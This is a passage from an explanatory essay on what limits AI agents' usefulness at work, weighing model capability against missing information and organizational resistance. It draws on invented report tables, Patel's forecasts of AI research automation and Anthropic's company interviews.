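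Missing information is a poor explanation for this, because the agents could test their ideas and see the results. The limit is more likely the models' ability to come up with new ideas. But the early results use only one paper for comparison, and it describes an idea that worked. Most human researchers who spent the same amount on experiments wouldn't have matched it either.

The results of the two tests are compatible, because a model can be very good at choosing the next experiment on a defined task and still be poor at inventing a method nobody has suggested.

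### How the two factors can multiply

Suppose an agent writes supplier reports, and a report is usable only if the agent has the right facts and also does the work correctly. The company can improve its documents so that the agent always has the facts, instead of half the time. Or it can switch to a model that does the work correctly 90% of the time, instead of 60%. The numbers in this table are invented:

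| Usable reports out of 100 (invented) | Agent has the facts half the time | Agent always has the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, correct 60% of the time | 30 | 60 |
| New model, correct 90% of the time | 45 | 90 |

Better documents add 30 usable reports with the old model and 45 with the new one. The new model adds 15 reports if the documents are poor and 30 if they are good. A company that makes both changes gains 60 reports. The model accounts for 15 of them if the company changed the model first and 30 if it improved the documents first, so there is no single correct figure for the model's contribution.

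Improving either the model or the information raises output on its own, so neither is the bottleneck in the strict sense. Which improvement helps more depends on where the company starts. If the agent had the facts it needed 90% of the time but did the work correctly only half the time, 45 out of 100 reports would be usable. Perfect documents would raise this to 50, and a perfect model would raise it to 90.

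Both changes also help when the manager's attention is the bottleneck. If the manager can check 20 reports a day, 6 are usable before either change. That rises to 9 with the new model, 12 with the better documents and 18 with both, because the manager wastes fewer checks on unusable reports. So knowing that human attention limits output isn't enough to decide whether to improve the model or the information.

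A better model may get the facts more often by searching more thoroughly, asking better questions or noticing that a document is out of date. The table assumes no such effect. In Li and colleagues' test, models differed in how many of the hidden requirements they found, so part of GPT-6 Astra's lead over Luna may have come from getting better information. When the model affects the information in this way, an experiment that counts only finished jobs can't separate the effects of the two.

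### Learning on the job

An agent that archives the wrong foreign supplier may repeat the mistake next month, even after the treasurer complains. Repeating it could count equally as a lack of information or as a weakness of the model.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, treats the limit as a weakness of the model. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he recalls having argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because of "the basic learning capabilities that these models lack." He also rejects the idea that a model like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. On this view, long instruction files make up for an ability that human employees have and models lack, so the effort these files require is a shortcoming of the model.

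For a company deciding what to do this week, the remedy matters more than whether the limit is attributed to the model or to the information around it. The manager can't build a model that learns from corrections, but can write down the treasurer's rule. Patel's description is more useful to an AI developer choosing what to work on, because a model that learned from corrections would save every customer from writing such notes.

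Even a model that learned perfectly would need someone to correct it the first time, and the correction would have to reach it. If the treasurer complains to the manager on the phone, the agent learns nothing. Companies can deal with this by letting AI listen to more of what employees write and say, but employees may not like it. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that AI can harvest, and the possibility of systems that listen to every meeting and chat. People who know an agent is listening may stop saying the frank things that would be most useful to it.

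Patel (2026) has changed his mind about how long such weaknesses will last. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason is that AI is already speeding up AI research. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

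Patel's other main reason comes from mathematics. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions" or find new fields of inquiry. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks the ability matters even less in AI research, because AI companies care much more about methods that measurably improve their models than about new theory. This makes an agent that keeps trying and combining known ideas valuable to them.

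This is a good reply for work where an experiment quickly shows whether an idea helps. It doesn't show that the same models will do well in the supplier office, where nobody measures most of the results. InnovationEval also suggests that the models still had far to go in October, even with experiments to guide them. But if Patel is right about AI research, the resulting models might learn on the job, and much of today's missing information would stop being a problem. He hasn't given up the earlier argument, which he repeated eleven days after announcing his change of mind.

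### When an agent works and nobody uses it

Some obstacles that customers described to Anthropic for *Working with AI* have little to do with the model or its information. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026) describes a law firm where a developer took less than a week to build an agent for conflict checks, which look for clients whose interests clash. Lawyers could request a check in ordinary language, but the new process moved complicated cases from lawyers to the staff who run the checks. The staff objected, and the firm shelved the agent and went back to the old process.

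A better model might have handled more of the complicated cases itself, but the agent already did what the firm had asked for. By deploying it, the firm had moved work from one group to another without the second group's agreement. Hochstein says the central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a field that studies people and automation, is that new automation changes the nature of people's work.

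At another company, an agent analyzed applications according to company policy and a person reviewed the result. The company wanted each reviewer to handle twice as many cases, and planned to cut the following year's new reviewer positions by more than 90%. The reviewers resisted. One manager asked how to motivate people to do twice as much, even if they were able to, and the company considered giving them gift cards. Human attention was the limit here because the reviewers had no reason to spend the time they saved on more reviews.

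*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that one executive found staff didn't want to reveal how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and only 7% directly benefited employees. If employees commonly hide the time they save, companies underestimate how much their agents already do.

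Some companies had problems with information as well. A chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. Heavy users also sent colleagues long AI-written texts, including seven pages of instructions for an IT team. Such a message may take seconds to write but more than ten minutes to understand, and a count of the sender's output would leave out the recipient's time.

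Other tools never got beyond a prototype. An accountant used AI to write a program that checks whether employers' pension contributions reach the right investment funds. The check had previously taken 80 hours and involved comparing records from dozens of systems and providers. Colleagues liked the program, but the company needed an outside contractor to build the full version, and months later nobody was using the program.

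By contrast, employee resistance ranked last among the barriers to adopting agents in a survey of 281 readers of The Information, a technology news site, behind technical, security and organizational problems. These readers may not have reached the stage at which resistance appears, since staff have little reason to oppose an agent that can't yet access company systems. Anthropic's interviews may also have overstated resistance, because interviewers asked people for their experiences, and a rebellion over doubled caseloads is easier to remember than a slow security review. The interviews can't establish how common each obstacle is, because the companies weren't a random sample.

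*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes how companies gained by reorganizing work around AI. Some gave one employee responsibility for a whole process. Others moved people to tasks that had become the bottleneck, including code review, sales judgment and strategic decisions. Moving people to the bottleneck follows from the strict definition of the term.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a broader version of this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it affects society will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. They and Patel disagree less about today's models than about how far success in mathematics and AI research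 will carry over to other work.

Six AI start-ups in Anthropic's study estimated that they would need four times as many employees, on average, without AI. Established companies can use the same models, but they have to rearrange existing roles, procedures and staff. The comparison offers some support for the view that the limit lies outside the model, but it is only suggestive, because the figures are the start-ups' own estimates and founders may choose businesses that suit agents.

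Organizational change also depends partly on the model. Few companies would reorganize a review department around an agent whose analysis is wrong in four cases out of ten, because the reviewers would have to redo much of the work. If a new model is wrong in only one case out of fifty, reorganizing may be worth months of negotiation with the staff. Better models can speed up the changes that Kapoor and colleagues expect to be slow, though companies and reviewers still have to agree on what the reviewers get in return.
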